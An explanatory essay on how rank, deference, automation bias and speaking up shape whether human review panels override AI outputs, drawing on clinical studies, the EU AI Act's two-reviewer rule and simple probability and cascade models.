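# How rank and speaking up affect whether review panels override AI outputs

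## What a review panel does, and what an override is

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for serious decisions usually ask people to check its output before anyone acts on it. Often several people share the check, such as a hospital team, a pair of radiologists, or two security staff looking at a face match. A review panel is two or more people who must jointly accept, change or reject an AI output. An override is a panel decision that differs from the AI output, and it can be right or wrong. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) points out that teams of professionals frequently oversee AI in hospitals, although much thinking about oversight starts from a decision maker "in the loop".

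In an invented case, three clinicians on a ward review the dose of a blood thinner that an AI system recommends for a patient. One is a consultant, the senior doctor responsible for the patient's care. The second is a registrar some years into specialist training, and the third qualified last summer. The newest doctor has read that morning's blood results, knows that the patient's kidneys are failing, and thinks the dose could cause a fatal bleed. The consultant glances at the screen and says the dose looks about right. Several things now have to go right, one after another, for the patient to avoid that dose.

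### From an error to an override

Someone on the panel has to notice the error. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers must have access to the sign of trouble, pick it out and interpret it correctly. On the ward, the sign is a blood result. If only the junior doctor has opened it, the other two can't see the error, however skilled they are. Much of the reason for having a panel is that its members know different things.

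A panel can also weaken scrutiny. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across the two people formally named as overseers. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014), a review of 26 studies, cites a similar concern from a small study, that clinicians who count on teammates to catch mistakes may feel less accountable for their own.

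Next, the junior doctor has to trust what the blood result seems to show. Okuyama and colleagues found that hospital staff speak up more readily when the clinical situation is clear and experience has given them confidence, and that they hesitate when they feel under-informed. The junior has to keep doubting the dose even though the consultant and the AI agree on it. A panel member has AI endorsement when the AI output supports their side of a disagreement with another member. How much the endorsement should count depends on whether the consultant had a dose in mind before seeing the AI's. If the consultant just read the AI's dose and agreed, the two should count as one opinion.

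People do not reliably make that discount. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with AI advice that combined one assessment from photographs and one from specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

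A dissenter is a panel member whose own judgement differs from the view about to prevail. The dissenter has to speak up, which means stating a doubt, objection or correction to someone who can act on it, not just remarking on it to a friend in the corridor afterwards. Organisational researchers also call this voice. In the model that Okuyama and colleagues adapted from research on employees, people weigh how safe it is to speak and whether speaking will do any good. Rank affects both. The authority gradient is the difference in rank or standing between team members, as it affects who challenges whom, and Morgan and colleagues cite evidence that it may keep junior clinicians from sharing opinions and even facts. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish members for raising doubts or hold it against them. A team can have both a steep gradient and psychological safety,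 for example when a consultant holds all the formal power but has taught the team that questions are welcome.

The other panel members then have to heed the objection. Okuyama and colleagues note that health workers who are aware of a problem often either speak up and get no response or say nothing. The two failures look alike from outside because the patient gets the same dose, but assertiveness training addresses only the silence.

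Even a persuaded panel still has to act, which takes effort and carries risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious when the examining doctor thinks it is a benign cyst. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient, justifying the lack of a biopsy, and facing liability if the tool turns out to be right. On the ward, the panel would have to cancel an order, work out another dose and record why. Gaube and colleagues accordingly list the authority to intervene separately from the skill and willingness to do it.

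An error is caught only if every step succeeds, so a team that does four steps well but usually fails at the fifth will let most errors through.

### Deferring to a colleague and trusting a machine

Suppose the junior doctor stays silent and the patient gets the dose. The junior may have deferred, which means going along with another person's judgement because of their standing, whatever one privately thinks. Or the junior may have shown automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, define as the human tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. A junior who defers may be certain that the machine is wrong, whereas one with automation bias has stopped checking, or has checked and then abandoned the result because the screen showed a different number.

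Two comparisons would help separate deference from automation bias. In the first, the consultant proposes the same dose from memory, without the AI system. If the junior still keeps quiet while privately disagreeing, that is deference. In the second, the junior reviews the AI's dose without the consultant. Accepting it points to automation bias, provided that the same junior would have spotted the danger without seeing the AI output. Otherwise, ignorance would explain the acceptance just as well. An experimenter can arrange these comparisons, but a hospital's ordinary records seldom contain them.

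Automation bias and deference to rank can also combine on a panel. The consultant accepts a wrong dose because the system produced it, the registrar accepts it because the consultant did, and the junior doctor goes along with both. All three have approved the error, though only the consultant trusted the system. A warning about automation bias might help the consultant, but it wouldn't help a junior doctor who already knows that the dose is wrong.

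### What the decision rule asks of a dissenter

How much the junior doctor must achieve depends on how the panel reaches decisions, and on what happens if it cannot reach one.

Consensus means that everybody must agree, but its effect depends on what happens when they don't. If nobody may give the drug until all three doctors approve the dose, the junior doctor can block it alone. If the AI's dose stands until all three agree to change it, the junior has to persuade both colleagues. A panel that says it works by consensus may never have stated which default it uses.

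Under majority rule, the junior needs one other member to agree, and the registrar becomes the person to persuade. The consultant's vote formally counts the same as anyone else's.

Many clinical teams have something closer to a deciding chair. Morgan and colleagues use the political economist Elinor Ostrom's term "nonsymmetric" rule for the clinical hierarchy, meaning that members count differently depending on their seniority and position. In England and Wales, each patient admitted to hospital has a named responsible consultant. If the consultant has the final say, the junior could convince the registrar without changing the decision, unless the registrar's support makes the consultant listen.

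Arbitration is a further review, by one or more people, that settles a disagreement between earlier readers. Some breast-screening programmes use it. The dissenter then only has to record the disagreement, and someone else resolves it. Rank can still influence the decision if the arbitrator knows which reader was senior.

A panel may also let any one member order a stop. The junior can then delay the drug until the panel has looked again, without having to persuade anyone. But a stop does not produce a better dose, and the right to order one is of little use to the junior if they are unwilling to use it in front of the consultant who writes their reference.

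A panel's written rules may differ from the ones it follows. Morgan and colleagues, applying Ostrom's approach, look for "rules in use", which people learn on the job and which may not be written down. A panel whose written rules call for a vote may in practice wait for the consultant to speak and then agree. A junior member of that panel has a vote but still needs to persuade the consultant.

### The four outcomes, and why more overrides can be worse

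An AI output is right or wrong, and the panel accepts or overrides it, which gives four combinations.

| | Panel accepts | Panel overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | Correct acceptance | Mistaken override: under-reliance |
| AI output is wrong | Mistaken acceptance: over-reliance | Corrective override |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under the definition it adopts, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A panel can fail to act on the difference even when one of its members has recognized it, as on the ward.

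The table simplifies in two ways. Overriding a wrong output doesn't always correct it, since a panel might reject a dangerous dose and choose another that is also wrong. Using the table also requires knowing which answer was right, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this will be difficult or even impossible for many oversight decisions.

People sometimes accept incorrect AI outputs and sometimes override correct ones. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), people who have too little trust in an AI system, or too much confidence in their own abilities, override accurate outputs. The override rate is therefore of little use without a record of which outputs people overrode. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow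 it in 66.7% of cases. They are right every time if they override only incorrect outputs, but in 33.3% of cases if they override only correct ones.

The acceptance rate is no better a guide. When Mishra and colleagues showed participants the two separate assessments behind a car's price, they followed the AI's advice more often but became no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The participants were individuals pricing cars online, and clinicians who know their patients may well do better.

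When an AI system is more accurate, a larger share of a panel's overrides may be mistaken, because there are fewer wrong outputs to catch and more right ones to reject. Suppose a panel overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, and always finds the right answer when it overrides a wrong output. If it reviews 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 80% of the time, it makes 120 corrective overrides and 40 mistaken ones, and correct decisions rise from 800 to 880. If it reviews 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 98% of the time, with the same override rates, it makes 12 corrective overrides and 49 mistaken ones. About four in five overrides are then mistaken, and correct decisions fall from 980 to 943.

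Real panels may grow more careful as a system improves, and the remaining errors may be easier or harder to spot, so the share of mistaken overrides need not rise this steeply. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a needless override delays a drug by an hour and a missed error kills the patient, 49 delays could be acceptable to prevent 12 overdoses. The same trade-off might not be acceptable in the thyroid case, where a wrong decision either way can do serious harm. A junior doctor who is wrong more often than right may still be well worth listening to, because a mistaken objection does much less harm than a mistaken override. The consultant can hear the junior out, check the blood result and keep the dose if the worry proves unfounded.

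### A legal requirement for two reviewers

EU law already contains one requirement for joint review, and it covers a technology that people are prone to over-trust. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people from faces, voices or similar traits without their active involvement. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people, each with the necessary competence, training and authority, have "separately verified and confirmed" it (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14* page). *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the draft version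 a "four-eyes" principle. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of a stadium that compares faces on its camera footage with a database to find the offenders after an incident during a match. The rule does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face.

The two-person requirement has broad exceptions. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

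The requirement does not bind anyone yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the application of Article 14 without changing its wording. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for this class of high-risk system. Under the amended transitional rules on EUR-Lex, the Act generally applies to systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

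Article 14(5) amounts to a consensus rule with inaction as the default. On paper, a reviewer who doubts the match can block action by withholding confirmation, unless another qualified person confirms the match. But the article does not by itself settle what happens when the two reviewers differ in rank. The explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and suggests that recording their separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. A stadium's security manager and a guard who reports to that manager could therefore be the two reviewers, if both have the required competence, training and authority. "Separately" suggests that each should check the match independently, but neither text requires the guard to decide before learning the manager's answer or specifies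 what happens if the guard disagrees. The manager might ask the guard to look again, or get the missing confirmation from a third person.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier note is the only psychological bias the Act names. The article has no similar provision on deference to a superior. If the guard confirms a doubtful match because the manager already has, the log will still record two verifications, even though the second was not independent.

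## Models of when a reviewer's doubt reaches the decision

Three reviewers have three chances to notice an error, but whether a panel of three catches far more errors than one person depends on what happens after someone notices one. The worked examples below show how the steps combine, using invented numbers rather than estimates for any real panel.

### Three reviewers and a wrong output

Suppose one senior and two junior reviewers check an AI output that is wrong. Each notices the error with probability 0.6, independently of the others. All three miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one of them notices it 93.6% of the time.

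In this example, a panel has one senior and two juniors, and each independently notices an AI error with probability 0.6. A senior who notices the error speaks up with probability 0.9, and the others heed the senior's objection with probability 0.9. For each junior, both probabilities are 0.5. One heeded objection is enough for an override. The senior therefore gets the error overridden with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486, and each junior does so with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. All three fail with probability 0.514 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.371, so the panel overrides the error about 63% of the time. A senior who decides alone and acts on every error they notice would override it 60% of the time.

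Most of the loss comes from errors that the senior misses. In 33.6% of cases, at least one junior sees the error and the senior does not, and the panel overrides in only a third of those. The rest of the loss comes from errors the senior sees, because a senior on a panel has to speak up and persuade others, unlike a lone decision maker. If the senior could override without anyone's agreement, and the juniors spoke and persuaded as often as before, the panel would override 71% of errors.

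Raising the juniors' chance of speaking from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the panel from 63% to 73%. Raising the chance that colleagues heed them by the same amount also gives 73%, because the two probabilities multiply. Doing both gives 86%.

Speaking up more also leads panels to override more right outputs, because reviewers sometimes doubt those too. Suppose each reviewer mistakenly doubts a right output with probability 0.1, and colleagues heed mistaken objections as readily as sound ones. The original panel then overrides 13% of right outputs, while a panel whose juniors speak and persuade as often as the senior overrides 22%. If the AI system is right 80% of the time, and overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer, the original panel makes about 825 correct decisions per 1,000 outputs and the second panel about 794. Accepting every output would give 800. The second panel does worse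 because every heeded objection leads to an override instead of a second look at the evidence.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

The 93.6% depends on reviewers missing errors independently. People who trained together, look at the same screen and find the same cases hard will often miss the same errors. Suppose half of the wrong outputs are easy to spot, and each reviewer notices them with probability 0.9, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer notices them with probability 0.3. Each reviewer still notices 60% overall, but an error that one reviewer misses is probably a hard one, which a colleague is likely to miss too.

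| Who reviews, and how their errors overlap | At least one person notices | Output overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Senior alone | 60% | 60% |
| Panel, errors missed independently | 94% | 63% |
| Panel, half the errors easy and half hard | 83% | 59% |
| Panel, everyone notices exactly the same errors | 60% | 54% |

With even a moderate overlap, this panel does no better than its senior member would alone.

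Real judgements overlap in this way, and people's errors overlap with the AI's too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos, to simulate small panels. A person and an AI system judged each case separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The two figures should have been about the same if people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, but the second person tended to err on the same cases as the AI.

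The difference matters when predicting a panel's accuracy by multiplying probabilities. If people are right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of this procedure is *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*. The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8, the formula gives 82.6%. Replacing only the tiebreaker's 70% with the observed rates, 47% in the second term and 71% in the third, lowers the result to 79.6%, slightly below the AI's own 80%. The people in these datasets judged alone and never spoke to one another, so the figures are evidence about noticing errors but not about the effects of rank.

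AI can also change how often people make the same errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Novices who had AI help during training became more accurate, but help during training was associated with more shared errors than help during the diagnostic task itself. In the second experiment, novices who had used AI in an earlier round of diagnosis shared fewer errors when they later worked without it. A hospital that trains all its junior doctors on one AI system could therefore make them more accurate but also more likely to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from one of them would be less useful.

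### Counting a copied opinion twice

In the next example, an AI system is right 80% of the time. Reviewers A and B each judge its outputs correctly 70% of the time, whether the output is right or wrong. If A approves an output and B objects, how likely is the output to be right?

If A judged independently, A's approval and B's objection are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so they cancel and the probability that the output is right stays at 80%. The probability that the output is right, A approves and B objects is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168. The probability that the output is wrong, A approves and B objects is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.042. The first is 80% of the sum of the two.

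If A merely copied the AI, A would have approved whether or not the output was right, so only B's objection counts as evidence. The two chances become 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the output is right with a probability of about 63%. The risk of error rises from one in five to more than one in three, although everybody in the room has said the same words.

A reviewer's approval is evidence that an output is right only to the extent that the reviewer is more likely to approve right outputs than wrong ones. If A judges independently, A approves 70% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If A always copies, A approves every output, right or wrong. Most real reviewers fall somewhere between. If A copies half the time and judges independently the other half, the probability that the output is right is 69%.

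The mistake grows with the number of reviewers who copy the screen. Suppose the consultant and the registrar on the ward both approve the dose and only the newest doctor objects. A panel that treats the two approvals as independent will put the chance that the dose is right at 90%, but if both doctors copied the screen, the chance is still 63%.

With these numbers the output is still more likely right than wrong, so B's objection would justify a check but not necessarily an override. But suppose B has opened the blood result and is right 85% of the time. The output is then 62% likely to be right if A judged independently and 41% likely if A copied. To be right as often as possible, the panel should accept the output in the first case and override it in the second, so it needs to know how A reached a view. Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment showed that people give weight to agreement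 even when it carries no information.

The 80% figure assumes that A's errors are unrelated to the AI's, but the tiebreakers in Berger and colleagues' data suggest otherwise. Even an honest, separate approval from A is therefore weaker evidence than the figure implies. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) makes the same point using research on advice, which finds that extra advisers help most when their errors are uncorrelated.

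### Why the order of speaking matters

Two papers from 1992 showed that sensible people who care only about being right can end up copying others and ignoring what they know, so copying need not come from laziness or fear.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be better, by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first. The second person infers that hint from the first person's choice. It cancels their own, so they fall back on the 51% odds and choose A. They would have chosen A with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from their choice, faces the same problem and also chooses A. All 100 people eat at A, though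 their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own hint, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after.

Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm that people who copy earlier choices do to those who choose after them. If people did not yet know their place in the queue, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

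*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) reached a similar result. An informational cascade occurs when a person's action no longer depends on their private information. In the paper's simplest model, both answers are equally likely at first, and each person has private evidence that points to the right answer with probability *p*. People see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them, and toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two people agree, the third person should choose the same answer, whatever their own evidence suggests. The first two agree on the right answer with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2 and on the wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2.

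If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and speak in turn, the first two agree on the right answer 59.5% of the time and on the wrong one 19.5% of the time. They split in the remaining 21%, and the third reviewer decides, so the panel is right about 74% of the time. If the same three people wrote their answers down before speaking and took the majority, they would be right about 78% of the time.

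The loss is greater when the best-informed member goes first. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone else should then follow the first person, even if that person is only slightly more accurate. They apply this to a veteran performing a task with novices. Later members would be better off if the first speaker were slightly less accurate than they are, because the second person would then use their own evidence and add to what the group knows.

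On many review panels, reviewers see the AI output before they form their own judgment. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who doubts the output should still think it 63% likely to be right, and approve it. The second reviewer knows that the first would have approved either way, so learns nothing from the approval, and the third is in the same position. The panel therefore approves every output unanimously and is right 80% of the time, the same as the AI alone. If the three reviewers judged separately and overrode the AI only when all of them objected, they would be right about 85% of the time. Researchers have tested having reviewers judge before they see the AI output.

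Banerjee notes that in the restaurant-style model with only two people, the outcome is as good as the set-up allows, because nobody comes after the second person to be misled. This does not show that a pair of reviewers checking a face match is safe, because the AI's match comes before both of them, which makes the second reviewer third in line.

A panel can weaken a cascade by changing the order in which its members speak. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be best for the least accurate people to decide first, though they find it hard to see how that order would arise spontaneously. On the ward, somebody would have to ask the newest doctor to speak before the registrar and the consultant, and show the AI's dose last. Rank is an imperfect guide to accuracy, however, since here the newest doctor is the one who has read the blood result.

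Cascades are also fragile. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), contrasts people who see only others' actions with people who also see the evidence behind them. The second group keeps accumulating shared evidence and eventually settles on the right choice. Suppose the first reviewer states the evidence behind the doubt instead of approving. The output is now 63% likely to be right. A second reviewer with an independent doubt should lower that to 42% and object too. Without hearing the first doubt, the second reviewer would have approved.

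Real reviewers follow AI less readily than this theory requires. When people in Berger and colleagues' data disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time. Resisting correct advice is inefficient for the individual, but it preserves private judgements that a group can use. However, those people faced no superior, and a junior who resists an AI may still defer to a consultant. Bikhchandani and colleagues themselves say it is often unrealistic for the first person to settle the whole outcome, and instead expect that person to have disproportionate influence.

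### Weighing whether to speak

The 1992 paper also mentions a way to escape bad conformity. If communication is credible and has no downside for the speaker, early deciders can explain their reasoning and people should converge on the right answer. But senior colleagues often don't find a junior's objection credible, and raising it can have downsides for the junior.

Okuyama and colleagues adapted from research on employees the idea that people weigh the safety of speaking up against its likely effect. The same idea is central to Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), a review that brought together scattered work on the subject. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (Schwappach and Gehring, 2014) describes the decisions of 32 cancer doctors and nurses in a similar way, and the wish to prevent serious harm was a strong reason to speak.

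Morrison's account is verbal, but it can be written as a simple inequality in which a reviewer speaks if *e* × *h* × *B* > *C*. Here *e* is the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong, and *h* is the chance that colleagues will heed the objection. *B* is the value of correcting the error, and *C* is the expected personal harm from speaking. Low rank reduces *h* and raises *C*, but a large enough *B*, such as a patient's life, can outweigh both effects.

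Pfrombeck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *The hierarchy of voice framework*, consider the power and status of the listener as well as the speaker. They follow the exchange from the decision to speak through to how the listener judges the speaker and reacts. The exchange can then reinforce or change either person's standing. A junior may get a better hearing next time if their objection saves a patient, or a worse one if it fails. *C* is therefore sometimes a gain rather than a loss, and some people speak partly to rise in the hierarchy. Morrison's second review, also titled *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022), reports that supervisors give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often.

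People decide whether to speak up less deliberately than the inequality implies. Morrison's 2014 review describes much silence as automatic, because fear can cut off careful thought and people come to believe early in life that challenging a superior is dangerous. A junior may apply that belief even to a consultant who would welcome the challenge, so reassuring them that the consultant is approachable may do little.

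There is also evidence against putting benefit and risk on a single scale. The 2022 review highlights a meta-analysis and a six-month study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, who found that speaking up depends most on whether people expect to have an impact, while withholding a concern depends most on psychological safety. A hospital that made it safe to object but kept ignoring objections might therefore reduce withheld concerns without getting much more constructive challenge. People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. In a 33-country study that Morrison describes, employees in cultures more accepting of unequal power reported more silence out of resignation or concern for others, but no more out of fear.

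### A junior facing a senior whom the AI supports

Together, these models imply that a junior reviewer is less likely to speak up when the AI agrees with a senior one. The agreement lowers the junior's own estimate that the output is wrong. It also makes colleagues less likely to listen, because they too see two opinions against one.

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, correcting an error is worth 100 and speaking up carries a penalty of 15. A senior has approved an output from an AI that is right 80% of the time. A junior who is right 70% of the time doubts the output, and expects colleagues to heed an objection half the time. If the junior realises that the senior copied the AI, the junior puts the chance that the output is wrong at 37%. Speaking is then worth 0.37 × 0.5 × 100, or about 18, which exceeds the penalty, so the junior speaks. If the junior takes the senior's approval for an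 independent judgement, that chance falls to 20%, speaking is worth 10, and the junior stays silent. A junior who realises that the senior copied the AI, but expects colleagues not to, may put the chance of being heeded at 30%. Speaking is then worth about 11, so the junior stays silent despite believing that the panel is wrongly counting the senior's approval as independent evidence.

An AI that agrees with the senior consultant could make it either more or less risky for a junior to speak up. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human-AI teaming* that people may find it easier to speak up on the basis of information from an AI, since they are less afraid of personal blame or of losing face. When the AI agrees with the consultant instead, the junior would lose that protection and have to contradict both. But the junior could also question only the AI's output, by asking whether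 it reflects this morning's kidney result. That would let the consultant change course without admitting a mistake. None of the models shows which effect is larger, and Nieberle and Fladerer note in *Voice Echoes* that researchers have only recently begun to concentrate on what happens to people after they speak up.

The most doubtful assumption in the three-reviewer example is that speaking and being heard are unrelated, since juniors choose when to speak. If each junior spoke on exactly the half of occasions when colleagues would listen, the panel would override 75% of wrong outputs, not 63%. If they spoke only when nobody would listen, it would override 49%, and only the senior's doubts would lead to overrides. The example also gives each person a fixed chance of persuading the others, although that chance may depend on how confident the speaker sounds, which experimenters have studied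 directly. Finally, it assumes that joining a panel doesn't change how vigilant each person is. If the three reviewers counted on one another and each noticed an error with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, the panel would override 54% of wrong outputs, less than the senior would alone with the original probability of 0.6.

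## Clinical studies of rank and speaking up

The three-reviewer example assumed that each junior who noticed an error had an even chance of speaking up. Clinical researchers have measured how often people actually speak up, usually by having a senior doctor give a wrong order and watching who objects. In all of these studies a person made the error, so they are evidence about whether people voice their doubts and whether others listen, but not about how readily people doubt a machine.

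### Orders by telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a study in which Charles Hofling and colleagues tested 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital without their knowledge. A researcher telephoned each nurse, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, and ordered 20 mg of the drug Astroten for a patient. The nurses had never met him. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was a placebo, and a hidden observer stopped them before any patient received it.

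In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The 95% compliance rate therefore includes both nurses who missed the error and nurses who deferred to the doctor. Even those who deferred seem to have believed the doctor, so perhaps few of them had objections to hold back.

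Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is loose, because most of these people were students and none was on the phone with an impatient doctor, but it is still a reason to be wary of surveys that ask reviewers whether they would challenge a bad output.

Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977, and only 2 of their 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Because both samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's nurses and from about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. The intervals are still far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

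The cause is harder to determine, because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which was also familiar to them, and they were free to consult colleagues. Knowing the drug could explain the result by itself, since a nurse who often handles Valium will recognise an overdose without reading the label. Knowing the doctor might have made the order more believable or the doctor easier to question. To isolate the effect of conferring, researchers would have to give two groups of nurses the same order for the same familiar drug, and let only one group talk to colleagues.

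Even if conferring did protect Rank and Jacobson's patients, a review panel confers under different conditions. The doctor was on the telephone, so a nurse could ask a colleague's opinion without the doctor hearing, whereas the consultant on a panel is usually part of the conversation. The nurse could also block the order by not giving the drug, but a junior reviewer whose consultant has the final say has to change the consultant's mind.

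### Wrong orders in simulated emergencies

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, used an error that trainees could hardly miss. They recruited 49 anaesthesia residents (doctors in specialist training) at two universities in Ontario and told them the exercise was about teamwork. An actor played a consultant who had supposedly just joined the residents' university and would soon be working with them. During a staged crisis, the actor told each resident to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused it. Most residents knew of the refusal, checked the blood and gave it anyway.

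The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of two operating teams played by actors, one of which behaved hierarchically. They scored the strength of each resident's challenge on a version of the Advocacy Inquiry Scale. Residents who asked an isolated question, or stated a concern without starting a discussion, scored around the middle. The two groups' median scores did not differ, but scores did differ by year of training. Final-year residents typically made effective challenges, while second-year residents typically got no further than an isolated question or statement.

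Rank may still have made a difference, because the consultant outranked every resident in both groups and only the atmosphere changed. A short time in a friendlier team may do little to change habits that residents have formed over years. The difference between second-year and final-year residents fits the idea that standing matters, but final-year residents also know more medicine, so their stronger challenges could reflect confidence in their own judgement.

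A senior's manner alone can also set the atmosphere. In an experiment reported in *Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015), a consultant made wrong decisions during a simulated airway emergency while following either a more hierarchical or a more inclusive script. The consultant was equally senior in both versions, so the design separates manner from rank. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* (Pack, Columbus and colleagues, 2022) also cites a randomised trial as evidence that subtle changes in a senior's behaviour and language can dramatically affect trainees' willingness to speak up.

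Practising teams do not necessarily do better than trainees. Delaloye and colleagues (2020), whose study Simply Psychology summarises, ran a simulated resuscitation of a child with 48 teams from several professions. An actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong heart-rhythm drug, and 24 of the teams followed the order. Those teams tended to challenge the order poorly and to face a more domineering actor. But the study did not randomly assign the actor's manner, and an actor may become more domineering when nobody objects.

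In some of these studies, a challenge counts even if it fails. Simply Psychology also describes an experiment by Violato and colleagues (2022), in which 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine watched a supposed senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to place a breathing tube in a mannequin. Thirty-eight (64%) challenged the anaesthetist directly. Students under a heavier mental load challenged more often, which the researchers had not expected. The 64% is the share of students who spoke up, while Delaloye's 50% is the share of teams in which the wrong order went through, so comparing them does not show that students are braver than professionals.

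Burtscher (2020) measured how often nurses spoke up in 39 teams in simulated acute care, where more senior colleagues may join partway through. Neither hierarchy nor leadership had a significant effect. However, a nurse may offer just as many suggestions after the consultant arrives but avoid the one remark that would contradict the consultant, and a count would not show that.

Standing also depends on more than formal rank. Pattni, Bould and Hayter (2017), in *Gender, power and leadership*, put respiratory therapists in an emergency led by either a male or a female superior. The therapists were more likely to challenge the woman, and did so more assertively and effectively. A woman may thus face more dissent than a man with the same job title, which protects her patients better even if it reflects less respect for her.

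### Objections that sound like questions

An error can go uncorrected when people say too little, as well as when they say nothing. *Facing hierarchy* (Garber, Posner and colleagues, 2022) studied the range of responses between the two. Eight obstetrics residents each saw a fetal heart tracing that called for an urgent caesarean, but the supervising doctor, played by a more senior resident they knew, declined to act. In interviews, the residents described three ways of responding.

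Some residents reported the tracing and left the supervisor to interpret it. Others arranged the facts so that the supervisor might reach the right conclusion without being told it. One resident described conveying more urgency without saying anything as explicit as "this baby might die". The most forceful were willing to contradict the supervisor, and one spoke of moving the patient to the operating theatre regardless.

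Hinting is safer for the speaker, but the senior can miss the hint. On the ward in the earlier example, the newest doctor might ask whether the dose is usual for someone with kidney failure. The consultant might take this as a request for teaching, say yes and move on. If asked later whether the junior had objected, the two doctors could honestly give different answers. Hints usually seem to take the form of questions. Most of the surgical trainees in *Young surgeons on speaking up* said they put their concerns as questions, and only some said they expressed them directly. Residents interviewed after the Jehovah's Witness simulation also described putting their concerns as questions.

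Garber's residents said they held back because they worried about their job prospects, thought the more experienced supervisor might know something they did not, and did not want the patient to lose confidence in the team by hearing its members disagree. A panel that meets in private removes the last reason but not the others. Fear was also prominent in *'You do not cross them'*, an interview study of 50 doctors in specialist training in Ireland.

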